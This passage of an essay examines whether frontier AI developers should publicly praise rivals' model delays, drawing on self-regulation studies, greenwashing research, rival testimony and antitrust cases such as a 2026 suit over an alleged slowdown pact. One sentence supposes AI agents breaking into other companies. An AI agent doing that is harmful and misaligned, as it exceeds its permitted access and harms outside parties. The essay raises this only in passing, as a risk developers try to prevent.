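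They explain the result by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. Overfishing hurts fishermen directly, because they catch less. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through other people's opinions, so its trade association can try to change those opinions without reducing the pollution. AI developers could do the same by praising each other's caution without becoming more cautious.

In a later study, published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that the programme had cut accidents by more than half, although members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Members apparently worked to prevent the sudden disasters that threatened the industry's reputation and neglected the routine emissions that few people noticed. If AI developers respond to the same incentive, they will work hard to stop their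 agents from breaking into other companies, but will be less willing to delay a model because of a danger the public can't see.

The American nuclear industry did better after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It set up an institute to inspect plants, which greatly reduced the risk of accidents, according to research that King and Lenox cite. The industry had fewer companies and less economic competition than the chemical industry, and a government regulator could shut down a plant that ignored the institute. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". In AI, the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are well informed but can't punish anyone, while the governments that could punish companies have seen less of what happens inside them.

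Responsible Care introduced outside certification after its leadership changed. According to Barnett and King, the leadership changed partly because published research suggested that the programme had not reduced members' pollution. King also cites a federal report that credits this research with a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Measurement and criticism by outsiders seem to have led to improvements that a decade of goodwill among members had not.

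### Why companies hide good conduct

Greenwashing means making a company look better for the environment than it is, often by publicizing a small improvement and leaving out a larger harm. It seems to be easiest when the audience can't check the company's claims. Liang and Teo describe a study of investment managers that had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. In the United States, signatories' investments scored no better on environmental and social measures than other managers' investments. Signatories that applied the principles to only some of the money they managed scored even worse. The American managers mainly served ordinary savers, who watch their managers less closely than institutions do. For the same reason, an AI developer would probably find it easier to impress the public with a pause that changed nothing than to impress a researcher it wanted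 to hire.

Honest companies have a reason to keep quiet when people expect greenwashing. A 2018 study by the management researchers Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis found that some companies did not publicize their place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good records on environmental and social issues. Carlos and Lewis argued that these companies feared looking like hypocrites, because boasting about sustainability invites people to search for contradictions. In a 2011 model by the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, when activists punish companies for disclosing only their good deeds, some companies disclose less instead of admitting the bad ones.

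Anthropic faces this problem. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints in October 2026 was interesting mainly because Anthropic had presented itself as cautious. A company without that image could have made the same deals for computing power without anyone calling it inconsistent. A developer with a mixed record may therefore prefer to delay a model without saying so. Anthropic kept its summer pause quiet for about a month, although embarrassment about the accidents that led to it would also explain the silence.

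A developer that holds back without saying so still makes its model safer, but it can't start a race to the top. In a post for LSE Business Review, Carlos and Lewis pointed out that companies that say nothing about their good conduct reduce the pressure on others to do the same. They also warned that activists who monitor companies could discourage the practices they want to promote. For AI, this means the public record probably understates how often developers hold back, and harsh reactions to announced pauses could make it even less complete.

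Credit can even lead a company to behave worse. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why some companies' performance declined after a good responsibility rating. The title refers to an era of "shareholder primacy", when many investors thought companies should put shareholders' returns first and might have taken a reputation for virtue as a sign of wasted money. Some of an AI developer's customers and investors may react the same way to praise for a delay. Carlos thinks ratings may still do good over a couple of decades by starting a debate (Allen, *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing*), but frontier developers may not have that long.

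### Is a rival's word worth more?

Credit from a rival could solve part of the hypocrisy problem, because the company that showed restraint would not have to praise itself. In a 2006 study, the organizational researcher Jeffrey Pfeffer and colleagues found that people thought better of someone when an agent praised him than when he praised himself, even though the agent stood to gain financially. A competitor should be more believable than a paid agent, because praising a rival could hurt its own business.

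Psychologists have often found that people trust statements that go against the speaker's apparent interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. In 1978 Alice Eagly and colleagues found that a speech against industrial pollution was more persuasive when the audience had expected the speaker to side with business.

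Political rivals are a closer parallel to competing companies. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. A correction from a Republican, whose party opposed the law, worked better than one from a Democrat or a neutral source. Republicans gained nothing by defending the law, so people had little reason to suspect the speaker's motives.

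A rival's praise can be much stronger evidence that a pause is genuine than the developer's own claim. Suppose half of all announced pauses are genuine, and a developer calls all of its genuine pauses genuine, but also 90% of its sham ones. Its claim then raises the probability that a pause is genuine only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that a well-informed rival usually says nothing, but praises 20% of genuine pauses and 2% of sham ones. Its praise raises the probability to 91%, while its silence lowers it only to 45%. If the two companies routinely praised each other, each praising 80% of the other's genuine pauses and 60% of its sham ones, praise would raise the probability only to 57%.

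American courts apply a similar principle. They normally exclude second-hand statements but can make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Without this limit, someone could admit to a small crime in order to blame a larger one on somebody else.

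The same test is useful for statements by AI companies. OpenAI's objection to the Pentagon's label for Anthropic deserves more trust than its claim that its own contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's, because the objection could have hurt OpenAI.

A company that praised a rival's six-week delay would also remind impatient customers that they would have to wait for the rival's product. Those customers might believe the praise and still switch to the company that gave it. The experiments on testimony measured whether people believed or liked the speaker, not whether they then rewarded the person or company the speaker had defended. The Kit Kat experiment did measure purchases, and the compliment did not increase sales of Twix.

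### How AI differs

Some of these findings are more relevant to frontier AI because it has few developers. A company gains little from improving its industry's reputation if it has 200 competitors, but a lot if it has four or five. With so few, it can also see which of them are doing their share. The nuclear industry's success suggests that being able to see this helps, although nuclear companies were not racing each other to build the first reactor.

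Being first matters much more in AI than it did to most of the companies that Cao and colleagues studied. Those companies could copy a competitor's recycling programme the next year without giving up their main product. A developer that copies a pause may fall behind other developers. Investors might therefore welcome a rival's pause, whereas the investors in Cao and colleagues' study saw a competitor's good conduct as a threat. If a delay does help competitors, they will feel less pressure to copy it. They could also be more generous with praise, since the company they praised would have just fallen behind.

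The worst harms from AI may also be much rarer and more extreme than those in the research. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of their calculations because it was so extreme, and the average accident they included injured about three or four employees. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what a catastrophe at one developer would do to the others. American regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the damage could be far greater than 1%. But companies learn from accidents that happen, and a developer that prevents a disaster by delaying a model can't prove it did, so its rivals have little evidence that the delay deserved credit.

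American law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have discovered that Responsible Care was failing. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers don't have to publish anything comparable about their pauses, so if their praise for each other came to mean as little as membership of Responsible Care, researchers might not be able to show it.

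## Can mutual praise turn into collusion or lower standards?

Companies that praise each other for holding back could be reducing competition in a way that harms their customers. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' friendly replies as the acceptance.

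The plaintiffs object to a joint decision to slow down, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions. They accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

### When a public statement becomes an offer

The lawsuit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down by its own choice hasn't agreed to anything. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have also refused to find an agreement when a few large competitors merely watch and adapt to each other. But if competitors agree to produce less, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the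 reasons for it. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Under another law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, an offer can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. The FTC's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006) describes a case about the coupon booklets in Sunday newspapers. Only two American companies, Valassis and News America, published them, and a price war had pushed the price of a page from $6 per thousand booklets to below $5. In July 2004, Valassis's chief executive proposed a truce during a conference call with analysts, knowing that News America would be listening. He said Valassis would stop undercutting its rival and would charge News America's customers at least $6. It would then look for "concrete evidence" that News America was doing the same, and resume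 the price war if it found none.

The FTC had no proof that News America accepted the offer, but it charged Valassis with inviting a rival to collude, and Valassis settled. Making the offer in public was no defence, and may even have made it more believable, because companies must not mislead their investors. But the FTC wanted to avoid discouraging legitimate speech, so it considered Valassis's intent, the likely effect, and whether the company had any business reason to reveal such details. In 2010 the FTC brought a similar case against the truck rental company U-Haul. According to Mondaq (2010), U-Haul had indicated on an earnings call that it would keep its rates up as long as its rival Budget stayed within 3–5% of them.

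### Three replies to a rival's delay

Suppose that Anthropic delays a model. OpenAI could reply "their delay was right", "we will delay too" or "we will delay if they do".

Saying "Their delay was right" carries little risk, because it is an opinion about a decision Anthropic has already made and does not commit OpenAI to anything. Agreeing with a rival's proposal is riskier, because the plaintiffs can describe a reply like Musk's "Dario is right" as accepting a plan to slow down.

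OpenAI can lawfully say "We will delay too" if it makes that decision independently, but a court might infer an agreement if the statement answered a rival's proposal or followed private talks. Altman's promise in September to "do the same" concerned evaluators, who don't limit what OpenAI sells. A remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may cause the companies more trouble. Three days after the essay, he said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This suggests private contact, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

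"We will delay if they do" is the riskiest reply because it has the same form as Valassis's offer. It doesn't break section 1 by itself, since nobody has agreed to it. But the FTC could challenge it as an invitation to collude, and it could become an agreement if a rival accepted. Anthropic said something similar in a June 2026 essay. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

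Anthropic's statement was much vaguer than Valassis's, naming no dates or models, and it had an obvious purpose besides profit. There are also more than two frontier developers, which makes collusion harder. These differences would probably help Anthropic in court. But a promise vague enough to be legally safe may not reassure a rival.

In the two-developer game, restraint often requires trust, and a conditional promise is an obvious way to create it. The law therefore discourages what might be the most useful of the three replies. Formal pauses have the same problem. Felstead observes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but would also help prove that an agreement existed.

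A developer can avoid collusion by making its promise depend on its own progress. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its November delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic thus told OpenAI what to expect without asking for anything in return. By contrast, if OpenAI offered to praise Anthropic in exchange for a longer delay, it would be rewarding Anthropic for restricting output.

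### Would a safe harbour help?

A company can't count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But the companies' lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

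Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several ways to reduce this uncertainty:

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research so that it also covers temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Companies using that law get the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it currently excludes agreements to restrict output.
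- Congress could copy a 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

Developers could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, each promising to pause when any of them failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failure would still restrict another's output. METR, which now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, can report on each without creating this problem, as long as neither has promised to pause when the other fails.

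In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

Amodei asked for only a narrow waiver, but politicians and regulators have been hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

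Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

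Praising a rival for a delay it has already completed needs no antitrust exemption, so antitrust law is a poor reason to withhold the praise. But lawyers may still advise silence now that plaintiffs have used executives' friendly remarks against them. This is one possible reason Altman and Brockman didn't mention Anthropic's delay on 30 November.

### Does praise lower the bar?

Even when praise is legal, it can do harm if it makes people satisfied with too little. Suppose safeguards need a score of 80 to be adequate, and the best developer scores 35 while the others score about 20. The others praise the leader and gradually catch up. Legislators then write the leader's practices into law, and everyone cites the law as proof that AI is safe. Every developer has maintained or raised its standards, but none is even halfway to 80.

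Some developers may also stay out of a race to the top. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 41%. If four of them cut their risk to 1%, the total falls to about 14%. That is a large improvement, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer, and praising the other four does not reduce that developer's risk.

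Mowshowitz considers even the leader's standard "woefully inadequate". His disagreement with Amodei is partly about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that excellent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If the same approach will work for much more capable systems, praising each improvement encourages developers to do more of what works. Otherwise, it makes people more comfortable with a project that good management can't make safe.

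Amodei replies that a developer first shows that a practice is possible, and the law can then require it of companies that would never have adopted it voluntarily. In passages Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that comply should still be liable if they fail to take reasonable care.

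This answers the objection about developers that don't join in, but only part of the one about low standards. A legal minimum based on what the leader already does may still be far too low, even if companies are free to exceed it. A developer that leads by example may not support binding rules, either. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The company later wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic later supported the milder SB 53.

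Developers have not clearly used each other's praise as an argument against regulation. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, but in the same reply he welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements. An opponent of regulation could still quote only the first half of that reply.

### Who should set the pace?

Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, gets rules that serve its own interests, often by keeping out competitors. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November proposals. The administration has also called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competition.

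Karpf is also suspicious, but he wants stronger public control of AI companies, not less regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, though not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's IPO. He objects to Amodei setting the pace, because all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. Under them, the government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

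Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that lets them in voluntarily. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He expects evaluators without that power to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours at Anthropic earn will eventually apply for jobs there.

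One test of these charges is what the proposals would require of Anthropic itself. As Karpf says, a law requiring evaluators would mostly burden Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic has already admitted them. But Amodei also proposes a wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor, and that wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying voluntarily. He would also let the government block risky training, and would keep companies liable even if they obeyed the new rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for these things.

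Other evidence supports the critics. The limits on state law in Anthropic's leaked draft bill are hard to reconcile with Amodei's later position. How a waiting period affects competition would depend on its design. If every developer had to wait 90 days, a company four months behind Anthropic would stay four months behind, and Anthropic could keep its lead with less effort. If only the most advanced developer had to wait, that company could make up three of the four months. OpenAI's proposed capability limits are still too vague to test this way.

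Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to make other frontier developers admit evaluators too. But Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators remains, because a legal requirement doesn't make them independent if the developer still pays them. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and choose the evaluators itself.

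A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be good policy, so officials need to judge it on evidence that doesn't come only from developers. A rival's praise can help officials confirm that a company delayed a model, but they can't use it to determine whether the delay was long enough.

### Giving credit without these risks

Suppose evaluators confirm in January 2027 that Anthropic waited the full six weeks before it began pretraining. OpenAI could then say that Anthropic delayed this training run, that outsiders checked the dates, and that Anthropic was right to wait. It could add that the delay leaves open whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate, and name a test that neither company can yet pass.

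This statement names a specific, completed act, so plaintiffs would struggle to present it as acceptance of a plan. It also doesn't endorse Anthropic as a whole. Because the evidence comes from evaluators, OpenAI doesn't need to ask Anthropic privately about its training schedule. Felstead warns that sharing commercially sensitive information, such as planned release dates, can make collusion between competitors easier even without a formal agreement.

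The statement also sets no terms for future output. OpenAI doesn't promise to match the delay, ask Anthropic to extend it, or threaten to speed up if Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI also names what is still missing, and so compares Anthropic with what safety requires and not just with other developers. The statement is more believable if OpenAI admits the same weakness, because OpenAI then can't use the criticism to claim that it is safer.

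This kind of credit is less useful for coordination because it doesn't tell Anthropic what OpenAI will do next. OpenAI may also lose some of the goodwill that companies earn by being generous to a rival, because it included criticism. If OpenAI wants to delay a model too, it can make that decision separately and announce it with its own safety reasons. The plaintiffs' lawyers may still present the two announcements together.
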